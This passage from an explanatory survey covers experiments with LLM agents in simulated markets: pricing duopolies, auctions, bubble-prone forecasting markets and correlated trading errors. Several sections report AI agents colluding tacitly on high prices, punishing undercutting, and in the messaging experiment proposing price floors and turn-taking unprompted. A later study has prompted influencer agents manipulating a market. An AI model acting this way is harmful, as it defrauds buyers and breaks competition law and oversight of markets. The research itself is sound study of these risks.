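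Erasing the insights may itself have affected prices, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions. The sentences' effect is modest compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, though it comes from one sentence in one round.

This is stronger evidence than just reading the notes, because the researchers changed the text and measured what the agent did next.

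### Repeated first-price auctions

Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions. Both valued the item at the same amount, v, in every round. Competition should push both bids up to v, or a cent below it, and leave the bidders with almost no profit.

The two prompt openings differed only in which fact they emphasised, and both facts hold in every first-price auction. One emphasised that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits", at least when the agent wins, and the other that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction".

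| Emphasis of the opening | Average profit per bidder | Implied average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | 11.5% of v | 77% of v |
| Higher bids win more often | 0.6% of v | 99% of v |

The seller lost more than a fifth of its revenue because of one clause in the buyers' instructions. The experiment used a 2023 model and only 12 runs for each opening, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current agents. Still, neither clause is an instruction to coordinate, and a lawyer reviewing the prompts would probably approve both.

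Fish and colleagues borrowed this auction from Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), who had studied it with Q-learning. A Q-learning program, which has no language model, tries different actions, records how much each earns, and gradually settles on the best. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that such programs learned to bid below value in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. In a first-price auction, a bidder does best by outbidding its rival by only one small step, which makes it easier for a pair to return to low bids together after experimenting.

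Bidding became more competitive when the programs were told, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving advertisers this information when it switched to first-price auctions. The GPT-4 agents also had it, but those with the low-payment opening still bid well below value. The information may have raised their bids somewhat, but there is no way to tell, because every version of the experiment included it.

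### High prices without punishment

According to the theory, sellers keep a price high by punishing anyone who undercuts it. But a high average price doesn't prove that sellers are punishing undercutting, because agents can also miss the competitive level by pricing badly, as some did in the double auctions.

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the price records. Among agents with the profit-focused opening, a price 10 cents lower from one seller was associated with a price about 1 cent lower from the other in the next round. With the undercutting reminder, the response was about 0.2 cents. Tran and Yu (2026) object in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that this pattern need not be punishment, because sellers who care only about current profit also partly match each other's cuts. They found a similar but larger response in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that they had set up to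 consider only the current round.

An alternative test is to copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compare the rival's prices in the two markets. A rival maximising only its current profit would match a little over a third of the cut. GPT-5.2, in the Fish setup, matched all of it and was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents that punished undercutting.

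Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Prices settled above the monopoly level in one session, settled low in two, and were still falling after 100 rounds in two others. In the remaining session, the two sellers charged different prices. Profit averaged 14% above the competitive level, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Fish and colleagues' own GPT-5.2 runs, it averaged 22% above that level. The two results are compatible because Tran and Yu ran fewer and shorter sessions. However, someone watching a single session would have found it hard to predict where prices would end up.

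As in the second-price auctions, the agents' writing did not reliably indicate how they would act. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

In one experiment, Tran and Yu trained two versions of a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, by trial and error in the pricing game. One version trained against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that often undercut it. When each version later played against its own copy, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one seller in the first pair was forced to cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond and the cut paid off. In the second pair, the other seller matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money.

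Years of price data from these two pairs would look almost identical, but the pairs would react in opposite ways to a new competitor that undercut them. Although the second result appeared in only four of nine training runs, it shows that a market can be easy to forecast until one participant changes.

### Other models and larger markets

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran the market with four sellers instead of two. It used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning at its lowest setting. In the table, the same model runs all four sellers, 0% is the competitive profit, and 100% is the monopoly profit. Each model had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

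| Model | Average profit on this scale | Near monopoly profit | In between | Near competitive profit | Priced far above monopoly | Priced below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 17 runs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

The averages are misleading for the bottom two rows. DeepSeek's markets mostly ended either near the competitive price or well above it. GPT-5 nano's average price was $2.62, far above the monopoly price of $2.05, and customers were leaving the market. Its low profits are therefore not a sign of fierce competition. Its prices did not settle in any run.

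Lee's records also show that prices can stay high with very little retaliation. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. Both cut their prices over the first 30 rounds or so, then mostly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Four Gemini markets stayed at their opening price of $3.00, and each seller in them earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

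Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92% of the way to monopoly profit, while a market with one seller from each provider reached 2%. Averaging the single-model results predicted mixed markets poorly. The averages were 48% for Gemini with DeepSeek and 52% for Claude with DeepSeek, but the actual figures were 73% and 33%. With 20 runs per combination, these individual gaps are only suggestive. Stability was easier to predict, since markets with two GPT-5 nano sellers rarely settled, whichever models the other two sellers used.

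Some differences between agents lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' two-seller markets. A pair of patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent's prompt told it to care only about the current round, and to 7% when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one only lowered the markup to 21%, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

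The evidence that collusion disappears with more sellers is weaker than it looks. Reported prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but these percentages all use the two-seller benchmark of $1.47, and competition among more sellers should push prices lower than that. With the same demand formula, the competitive price is $1.33 for four sellers and about $1.31 for five. Against those benchmarks, the four-seller price was 23% too high and the five-seller price about 15%. Prices did take longer to settle with more sellers, and with five they never settled.

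### What the agents can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, held the market fixed and varied how the agents were set up. Some of their markets were more competitive than the ones above because the products were identical and the cheapest seller took every customer, which should push prices down almost to cost.

Agents still kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. Prices ended up near the competitive level when agents received only summaries and set a price range for 25 rounds at a time. The researchers changed one feature at a time in the milder market, where products differed. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, while having agents set a range instead of a single price made little difference. This fits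 the loop described earlier, since an agent that can't see its rival's prices has trouble working out how the rival responds. However, individual runs varied widely, and there were only five per setup.

In one run, the loop pushed prices up. The LLM agent faced a simple program that raised its price one step after making a sale and lowered it one step after making none. This rule was completely transparent and contained nothing about cooperation. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price exactly. Equal prices split the customers, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price, and the agent kept following. Both reached the maximum allowed price in round 21.

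Matching did not always work. A more sophisticated learning program stayed just below the LLM agent's price and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds, and the agent eventually gave up its high price.

### Agents that can send messages

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested explicit collusion among LLM agents. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds with instructions to maximise their total profit. They could send each other messages, but the prompt did not suggest what to use them for and allowed the agents to stay silent. Each trade took place at the midpoint between the matched bid and ask, so sellers gained from raising their asks.

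Sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning. One agent told another, "No undercutting ensures clearing at bidmax=63". Another LLM, OpenAI's o3, read the game logs and scored each game for illegality out of 10. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with DeepSeek R1 at 71%, Claude Opus 4 at 36% and GPT-4o at 23%.

The transcripts are good evidence that LLM agents will propose price-fixing without anyone asking them to. The percentages deserve much less trust:

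- They depend on one model's judgement, and o3 was itself a player, with a score of 51%.
- Some high scores went to deals between a buyer and a seller. Claude Opus 4 got a 9 for arranging to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. An exchange might well ban this, but it is closer to haggling than to a cartel of sellers.
- The prompt described the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and explained that another system handled risk checks. An agent could reasonably take this to mean that legality was someone else's job. Real firms may write similar prompts, but the scores could be quite different without that line.
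- No people played the game. Three human sellers with a profit target and a private chat might have done the same, so the experiment can't show that LLMs are more prone to collusion.

The scores also measure what agents wrote, not how far prices rose. Tran and Yu let a different set of LLM traders send one message per round, and about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the other traders didn't respond when one deviated. In a live market, explicit deals would at least leave a written record for investigators, whereas the silent agents in the pricing experiments left only prices and private notes.

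### Speculators who exploit trend-followers

Traders in a financial market collude differently. Suppose several speculators learn that a stock is worth more than its price. Each wants to buy, but every purchase raises the price and reveals some of what they know. If they all bought less, they would make a larger total profit.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), Q-learning programs replaced the speculators and learned to hold back in this way without communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that they learned this in two ways. When there was little random trading, the programs learned that buying too aggressively would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot of random trading, there was no such threat, but the programs had tried aggressive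 trades, lost money through bad luck and abandoned them. Goldstein calls the second "artificial stupidity".

The follow-up by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, is more worrying for stability. It gives the programs some ability to plan ahead and adds investors who buy after prices rise, along with arbitrageurs who have too little capital to correct mispricing fully. If good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110, the programs buy together until the price passes $110. The trend-following investors then buy too, pushing the price higher. The programs sell to them at the inflated price, and it falls back to $110. The programs learned this pattern without exchanging messages or being told to manipulate the market.

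This could make prices swing far more than the news justifies, but it is not yet evidence about LLM agents. Q-learning programs learn their strategies over huge numbers of practice rounds, whereas an LLM agent usually starts trading with only a prompt and a short history. Goldstein argues that such simulations should carry over to real markets because the programs don't know they are in a laboratory. That answers one common objection to experiments on people, but the programs' strategies still depend on the simulated market they trained in, including how many trend-followers the researchers put there.

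Tran and Yu tested LLMs in a related trading market without trend-followers and found no collusion. None of the uninstructed agents punished a rival for trading aggressively, and their profits were at or below the competitive level. They also had less to gain from colluding, since a perfect cartel of two traders would have earned only 12.5% more than two competing traders, compared with about 50% more in the two-seller pricing market. If planning programs did start to trade this way, an LLM agent instructed to follow trends would be more likely to lose money to them than to join them.

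## How price forecasts feed back into prices

Participants in a forecasting market earn money only by forecasting accurately, so unlike the sellers in the pricing experiments, they don't gain from high prices. Even so, groups of people have driven the price to about 15 times the asset's value, and so have some groups of LLM agents.

### A market made of forecasts

Cars Hommes and three colleagues designed the best-known market of this kind for human participants and described the results in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). Six people each advise a pension fund, which can keep its money in a bank account at 5% interest per period or buy a stock that pays an average dividend of 3 guilders. The advisers have one task, which is to forecast the stock's price over 50 periods. A higher forecast makes the fund buy more, and a computer finds the price at which the funds'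 total demand equals the fixed supply:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Participants know the interest rate and the dividend, so they can calculate the fundamental value (3/0.05 = 60). They don't know the equation, the number of other advisers or anyone else's forecasts.

This is the positive-feedback equation from the 2009 experiment without the noise, but the timing is different. Participants' average forecast for the next period sets the price in the current one, and they must submit their forecasts before they see that price. In period 10, for example, they know prices up to period 9 and forecast the price in period 11.

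As in the 2009 market, a forecast that misses by 7 or more earns nothing. The software also rejects forecasts above 1,000, which participants discover only if they try one. The highest possible price is 955.24, which occurs when all six forecasts are 1,000.

Five of the six human groups produced large bubbles, possibly because a few irrational people had too much influence in such small groups. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, tested this explanation by running the same market with 21 to 32 people, where individual mistakes might cancel out. Six of the seven larger markets still had large bubbles, and in most of them the first bubble peaked by period 16, compared with period 22 at the earliest in the small groups. Participants earned almost nothing while a bubble lasted.

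### How a trend sustains itself

Bao and colleagues use a simple rule to describe the forecasting habit behind the bubbles:

forecast = last price + g × (last price − the price before it)

The number g measures how strongly a forecaster extends the trend. The forecast equals the last price when g is 0, and the last price plus the last change when g is 1.

Suppose all six forecasters use this rule with the same g, and let x be the gap between the price and 60. Putting the rule into the price equation gives

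x now = [(1 + g) × x one period ago − g × x two periods ago] / 1.05

Dividing by 1.05 shrinks the gap, because the dividend is fixed, so a higher price makes the stock a worse deal compared with the bank account. The trend term widens the gap whenever the price has just moved away from 60.

To see which force wins, look for solutions in which the gap is multiplied by the same number, λ, every period. They must satisfy

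λ² − [(1 + g)/1.05] × λ + g/1.05 = 0

The two solutions for λ have a product of g/1.05. When g is below 1.05, both have magnitude below 1 and the price returns to 60. When g is above 1.05, at least one has magnitude above 1 and even the smallest disturbance grows. The threshold is one plus the interest rate, so a lower interest rate makes the market easier to destabilise.

The table shows what the equation gives after an outside event moves the price from 60 to 64. The numbers are illustrative, not experimental results.

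| Round | g = 0.4 | g = 1 | g = 1.3 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 109.8 |
| 6 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 100.7 | 380.5 |
| 9 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 118.1 | 955.2 |
| 12 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 120.6 | 524.0 |

The trend-extending agents in the earlier example had a g of 1, just below the threshold, so their bubble peaked near 76 and then deflated. With a g of 1.3, the price swings above and below 60, and each swing is larger than the last. With a g of 2, the price keeps rising until it reaches the ceiling.

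The last column also shows how a bubble can burst without any bad news. Once every forecast is at the 1,000 limit, the price stays at 955.2 for two rounds. The forecasters see no trend, so they forecast 955.2 again. Dividing by 1.05 lowers the price to 912.6. From then on the trend is downward, and three rounds later the price is about 3.

### Fifteen models in the same market

Earlier experiments had suggested that LLMs would keep prices in such markets stable. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), for example, agents usually traded close to fundamental value in both single-model and mixed-model markets.

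In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents in the 2008 market and found a much wider range of behaviour. The agents received the human participants' instructions, plus a request to explain each forecast and reply in a fixed format. Before each forecast, an agent saw the price history, its own past forecasts, its earnings and its last two replies.

The study covered 15 models from Alibaba, the research institute Ai2, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. In the first set of experiments, all six agents in a market ran on the same model. Saxena and colleagues counted a run as a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table converts their measures of overpricing into prices.

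| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| OLMO-Instruct | 20 | 0% | 68 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 0% | 65 | 78 |
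| R1-Qwen | 17 | 0% | 65 | 73 |
| R1-Llama | 19 | 0% | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 0% | 58 | 61 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |

For 14 of the 15 models, all but Qwen3-32B, either every run produced a bubble or none did. It is therefore easy to forecast whether a market of OLMO-Think agents will form a bubble, even though its average price is seven times what the asset is worth.

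Some of these percentages come from very few runs. Zero bubbles in six runs is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. The true rate is probably much lower for Gemini 3 Flash, because its agents forecast exactly 60 every time, but we can't conclude that for GPT-4o mini.

Avoiding bubbles is also a weaker condition than rational expectations, the usual assumption in economics that people's forecasts are right on average. Only GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini models came close to meeting that assumption. In markets run by the other seven models that avoided bubbles, at least 79% of agents made systematic forecasting errors.

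Rational expectations allow one kind of bubble. If everyone expects the price's gap above 60 to grow by exactly 5% per period, the price equation produces that growth, because the rising price makes up for the low dividend. Saxena and colleagues tested whether the bubbles grew faster than this, which would indicate speculation. All of o3-mini's bubbles did, as did 95% of Qwen3-14B's and 71% of OLMO-Think's.

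Only one of o3's six bubbles passed the test, probably because the test covered so few periods. A gap that grows by 5% per period takes about 47 periods to increase tenfold, and o3's bubbles peaked in about eight.

### What makes a model form bubbles

Bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability. Saxena and colleagues measured each model's ability with three tests of mathematics, science and coding. To see how strongly each model would extend a trend, they also showed every model the same history of gently accelerating prices, from 53.65 to 67.47, and asked for a forecast two periods ahead.

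The weakest models didn't extend the price trend steeply enough to start a bubble. Most of the strongest models calculated that the stock was worth 60 and forecast that price. The models in between could fit a curve to accelerating prices, and some kept forecasting along it to much higher prices.

The way agents extrapolate strongly affects the price. Suppose the price again moves from 60 to 64, but agents extend the last percentage change over the next two periods instead of adding a multiple of the last change in guilders. The price then reaches its ceiling in the fifth round, according to the equation. This kind of non-linear reasoning was common in the written explanations from runs with bubbles, and references to fundamental value were rare.

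Qwen3-14B allowed a cleaner test because users can turn its reasoning on and off. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but suggested in the prompt that agents consider quadratic or exponential trends, bubbles formed in 52% of another 40 runs. The new prompt may also have changed the forecasts in other ways, but the on-off comparison is strong evidence that reasoning contributed to the bubbles.

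So for this model, thinking before answering caused the bubbles, which suggests that smarter agents may not steady a market. More reasoning helps only if it leads an agent to the fundamental value and the agent then stays there, which depends on the other agents in the market.

### One mixed market, five outcomes

Saxena and colleagues next built a market in which each of the six agents ran on a different model, and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. In earlier markets where all the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles. R1-Llama and Gemma never had, though their forecasts were biased. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini had stayed at or very near 60.

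| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with large swings only in the first 25 periods | 30% |
| Bubble, with large swings only in the last 25 periods | 12% |
| Bubble, with large swings in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, little volatility | 30% |
| No bubble, some volatility | 18% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs (52%), although only two of the six models form them on their own. Averaging the six single-model rates would have predicted 33%, which is not far off, since 50 runs can only place the true rate between about 38% and 66%. Forecasting any single run is the larger problem, because even someone who knew exactly which models were in the market could predict a bubble little better than a coin toss.

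In six runs, the price was fairly calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed, so a risk manager who checked one of those markets halfway through would have found nothing wrong.

Lowering the temperature, which makes the models' output less random, did not make the results consistent across runs. The main experiment used a temperature of 1. At 0.7, 7 of 17 runs had bubbles, and at 0.3, 11 of 20 did. However, late bubbles disappeared at the lower temperatures, so randomness may contribute to those.

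### Agents that hold at 60, and agents that stop

The trend rule helps to show what must have happened in the runs with bubbles. Suppose some of the six agents always forecast 60 and the others extend the trend. The agents at 60 dilute the trend, so the others have to extend it more strongly to destabilise the price:

| Agents that always forecast 60 | Value of g above which the price is unstable |
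|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 3.15 |

If the four models that avoid bubbles on their own had all kept forecasting 60, the other two would have needed to add more than three times the last price change to every forecast. Forecasts of 60 would also have limited how high the price could go. If only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed roughly 655, even with the other four forecasting the 1,000 limit. Saxena and colleagues observed prices well above that, so at least one of the two must have moved away from 60.

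The payment rule gives agents a reason to extend the trend. In the second round of the illustration with g = 1, an agent that extends the trend earns about 1,106 of a possible 1,300 points, while one that forecasts 60 earns nothing.

Each agent that gives up on 60 also makes the trend harder to stop. With two agents still at 60, the market is stable at a g of 1.4. If one of them switches to following the trend, the threshold drops to 1.26 and the market becomes unstable at the same g, which gives the one agent still at 60 more reason to switch. If early prices happen to stay flat, no agent has a reason to leave 60 and the market can remain calm. This is probably why identical markets ended so differently, though Saxena and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

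### A stronger model among five trend-followers

To see how one agent adapts, the researchers put a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Each began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when the price moved elsewhere.

GPT-5 mini at first combined the fundamental value with the trend in its forecasts, and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to work out how the other participants were forecasting, and based its own forecast on what it expected them to forecast next.

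| Sixth agent | Periods for the bubble to form | Periods for the price to fall by half | Sixth agent's points per period | Each Qwen3-14B agent's points per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320.1 | 405.8 |

Every one of these markets had a bubble. Gemini 3 Flash made the bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 mini made the price rise and fall more gradually, which is what Saxena and colleagues mean when they write that it dampened volatility.

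Gemini 3 Flash earned far more than the trend-followers around it, while GPT-5 mini earned less than they did. This is more worrying than the rest of the table, because a firm that compared the two agents by earnings would choose Gemini 3 Flash, the one that made the market less stable.

Human forecasters switch rules too. Bao and colleagues describe a participant who followed the trend for the first half of the experiment and then forecast prices near 300. Another, who was earning nothing during a bubble, forecast zero to try to bring the price down.

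Economists represent this behaviour with heuristic switching models, in which each forecaster has a short list of rules and moves towards whichever has worked best lately. Bao and colleagues found that such a model could reproduce the typical pattern of bubbles and crashes, and that a strong trend-following rule made the bubbles larger. GPT-5 mini's behaviour fits this kind of model reasonably well. Gemini 3 Flash's is harder to fit because its forecasts depended on its own theory about the other agents, which a researcher would not have known to include in the list of rules.

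### Why a calm record says so little

Agents adapt to each other, so it is hard to use single-model tests to predict how a mixed market will behave. Those tests show how an agent responds to copies of itself, and they may contain no information about how it would respond to other models.

Gemini 3 Flash is an extreme case. When all six agents ran on it, the price was 60 in every period. An agent in that market would forecast 60 whether it always forecast the fundamental value, repeated the last price, or extended the trend, which was flat. These rules can be told apart only when the price moves, so more runs with six Gemini agents would not have helped.

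In Lee's pricing experiments, too, averages of single-model results were a poor guide to markets that combined models. But some mixed markets are predictable. Five Qwen3-14B agents formed a bubble every time, whichever model joined them. Outcomes may vary mainly when no single type of agent dominates, but this is still a guess, because Saxena and colleagues studied only one mixed market whose outcomes varied.

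Shared errors made up 41% of the six models' total squared forecasting error in that market, which suggests that using different models does not by itself prevent agents from making the same mistakes.

### How much the forecasting market leaves out

In this market a computer turns forecasts into trades. No agent can run out of money, and a bad forecaster has the same one-sixth influence on the price in period 50 as in period 1. In a real market, losses would eventually shrink an unsuccessful trader's influence. They could drive out reckless trend-followers, but also traders who bet too early on a return to fundamental value.

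There is some evidence that the results don't depend on having participants submit forecasts instead of trades. Bao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose their own trades and earned the profits, and bubbles formed even more easily than in the forecasting version. For LLMs, the closest comparison is *Dissecting AI Trading*, in which agents submitted orders to a simulated auction. These agents also expected past price movements to continue, and they gave the most weight to recent ones. When buyers wanted more shares than sellers offered, prices tended to rise later, as in classic experiments with people.

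The 1,000 limit is more artificial, because real markets have no hidden ceiling that reverses a trend when prices reach it. The average peaks of 913 to 954 in the three largest sets of bubbles are close to the maximum of 955, so they mostly reflect the rules of the experiment. They don't show how high those agents would have taken the price without a limit, or what would have ended the bubbles.

Saxena and colleagues also found that o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 named the 2008 paper when shown the experiment's instructions. None of the models correctly gave the bubbles' peak, which was near 1,000, and most put it between 100 and 300. The smaller models showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

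Saxena and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge did not drive the main results. This is convincing for Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, which formed bubbles without such knowledge, but less so for Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes referred to the price equation even though it was not in its prompt. Some of Gemini's advantage over the five Qwen agents may have come from knowing how the experiment worked. It is realistic for one agent to have better information than its rivals, but the size of the advantage here could be specific to a published experiment.

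Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The most capable models studied mostly forecast 60 in single-model markets, so their successors may well do the same. Their forecasts could still differ in mixed markets, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini also forecast 60 in single-model markets but stopped doing so when they shared a market with agents that forecast other prices.

### When the prompt fixes the strategy

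The agents in *Machine Spirits* had a goal and could choose any way of reaching it, whereas the prompt in Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market gives each agent a strategy. Lopez-Lira's agents all ran on GPT-4o and followed their instructions closely. In an early draft of the paper, agents with an optimistic prompt chose to buy in 91.4% of their decisions, while value investors did so in only 2.1%, in a market where the price was often far above fundamental value.

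In two of the scenarios, the fundamental value was $28, but the price started at $14 in one and $56 in the other. Both had two agents with no particular strategy, two optimists, two speculators and two market makers, which offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. The price moved clearly towards $28 when it started at $14, but was still far above $28 after 15 rounds when it started at $56.

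Lopez-Lira concludes that, under these conditions, LLM agents were better at correcting prices that were too low than prices that were too high. The choice of agents could explain much of this. All of them could agree that the shares were cheap at $14, but the optimists still wanted to buy at $56, and the scenario had no pessimists to oppose them.

The trading rules also favoured high prices. Agents could not sell short (borrow shares to sell in the hope of buying them back for less), so an agent that considered the price absurdly high could only sell the shares it owned. Buyers had plenty of money, since each agent normally started with $1 million in cash and 10,000 shares. At $56 a share, two optimistic agents with that much cash could buy about 35,700 shares, more than the 30,000 that three other agents started with.

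The experiment began at $56 and the agents only failed to correct that price, so it is also a stretch to say they created a bubble. A later scenario is closer to a bubble in the usual sense. The price started at $28, and agents could post messages to each other. Two influencers had instructions to manipulate the market, four herd followers were open to persuasion, two value investors traded on fundamentals, and one contrarian argued against the crowd.

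The influencers called the stock undervalued, and the herd followers repeated the message and bought. By round 2 the price was $30.80, 10% above fundamental value. The value investors sold at the higher price, the influencers began to call the stock overvalued, and the price fell. The contrarian had warned that the price was too high, but this had no effect. The result shows that prompts can produce a small bubble in a market that starts at fundamental value, but not that LLM agents would manipulate a market without such prompts.

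In Lopez-Lira's simulations, prices could either form bubbles or underreact to information, depending on the mix of agents. He reports the price paths but not how much they differed between reruns, so his results can't be compared directly with the 50 runs of the mixed forecasting market.

His method can reveal how an agent would react to prices its market has never reached, which the record of a calm market cannot. He showed agents prices from 0.1 to 3.5 times fundamental value and recorded what they would do at each one. Value investors bought below fundamental value and sold above it, while momentum traders responded less to value and more to recent price changes. These results are a reliable guide only while an agent keeps the same strategy, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini changed theirs within a single run.

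## How agents with similar errors move a market together

In the mixed forecasting market, agents on six different models still made some of the same mistakes. Mistakes in opposite directions can offset each other, because one agent's bad purchase is matched by another's bad sale and the price barely moves. But correlated errors, which many agents make in the same direction at once, leave a surplus of buyers or sellers.

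### Why more agents do not remove a shared error

Suppose each of N agents makes an error that averages zero over many situations and has a variance (average squared error) of σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To find the variance of the average error, add the N variances (σ² each) to the N(N − 1) covariances between agents (ρσ² each), then divide by N². This simplifies to

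variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot bring the total below ρσ².

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to LLM traders. It estimates a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48.

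| Agents | Variance if errors are independent | Variance with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.0030 | 0.0116 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0100 |

Going from 7 to 1,000 agents removes 99% of the variance if their errors are independent, but only about 13% if the errors are partly shared. With partly shared errors, 1,000 agents reduce the variance about as much as two independent agents would.

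The last row is a calculation, because Ross and colleagues measured only seven models. It assumes that any two of the 1,000 agents differ as much as two of those models do. If the agents ran on the same seven models in equal numbers, and copies of a model made identical errors, the variance would stay at 0.0116 no matter how many agents joined.

A shared error can also build up, because each round starts from the last round's price. Suppose agents' trading closes a fifth of any gap between price and value each round, but a mistake they all make also pushes the price down by $1 a round. The price falls until it is $5 too low, where the correction is also $1 a round and cancels the push.

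Correlated errors make prices less accurate, but they don't make the market harder to forecast for someone who can run the same model, because one agent can be a fairly good guide to what the others will do. In a very large group, one agent's error accounts for a share ρ of the variation in the average error. That share is 48% with these figures, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 independent agents.

### Whether better models act more alike

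Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation by giving seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five responses per scenario and estimated how strongly each model traded on the gap. They then compared the rest of each model's trading, which they call non-corrective behaviour, across all 21 pairs of models.

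Pairs of models with higher general capability had more similar residuals. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% of the variation in similarity between pairs when the researchers measured capability by human votes in Chatbot Arena, and 58% when they used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability was the only significant predictor in both cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour, and call for audits that measure the correlation directly.

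The capability result is plausible, but the statistics make it look more certain than it is. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. GPT-5.4-nano also ranks third of the eight models in the appendix on one capability measure and second from last on the other, though the experiment used only seven of the eight and may have left it out.

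If two models both give sensible weight to an analyst's view, their trades will correlate even after the researchers remove the response to the price gap, though neither model has made an error. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, and random variation lowers any measured correlation. Some of the apparent convergence among stronger models could therefore come from each model answering more consistently.

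The finding about providers is much weaker. The eight models come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, which is far too few to show that the provider makes no difference.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 LLMs on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. This rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after the researchers accounted for accuracy and other differences. More accurate pairs also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different base architectures.

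This sample is much larger, though it covers exam questions rather than trades, and it supports only one of the two claims. More accurate models do seem to make more similar mistakes, and sharing a provider increases the similarity.

### The same market with true and false signals

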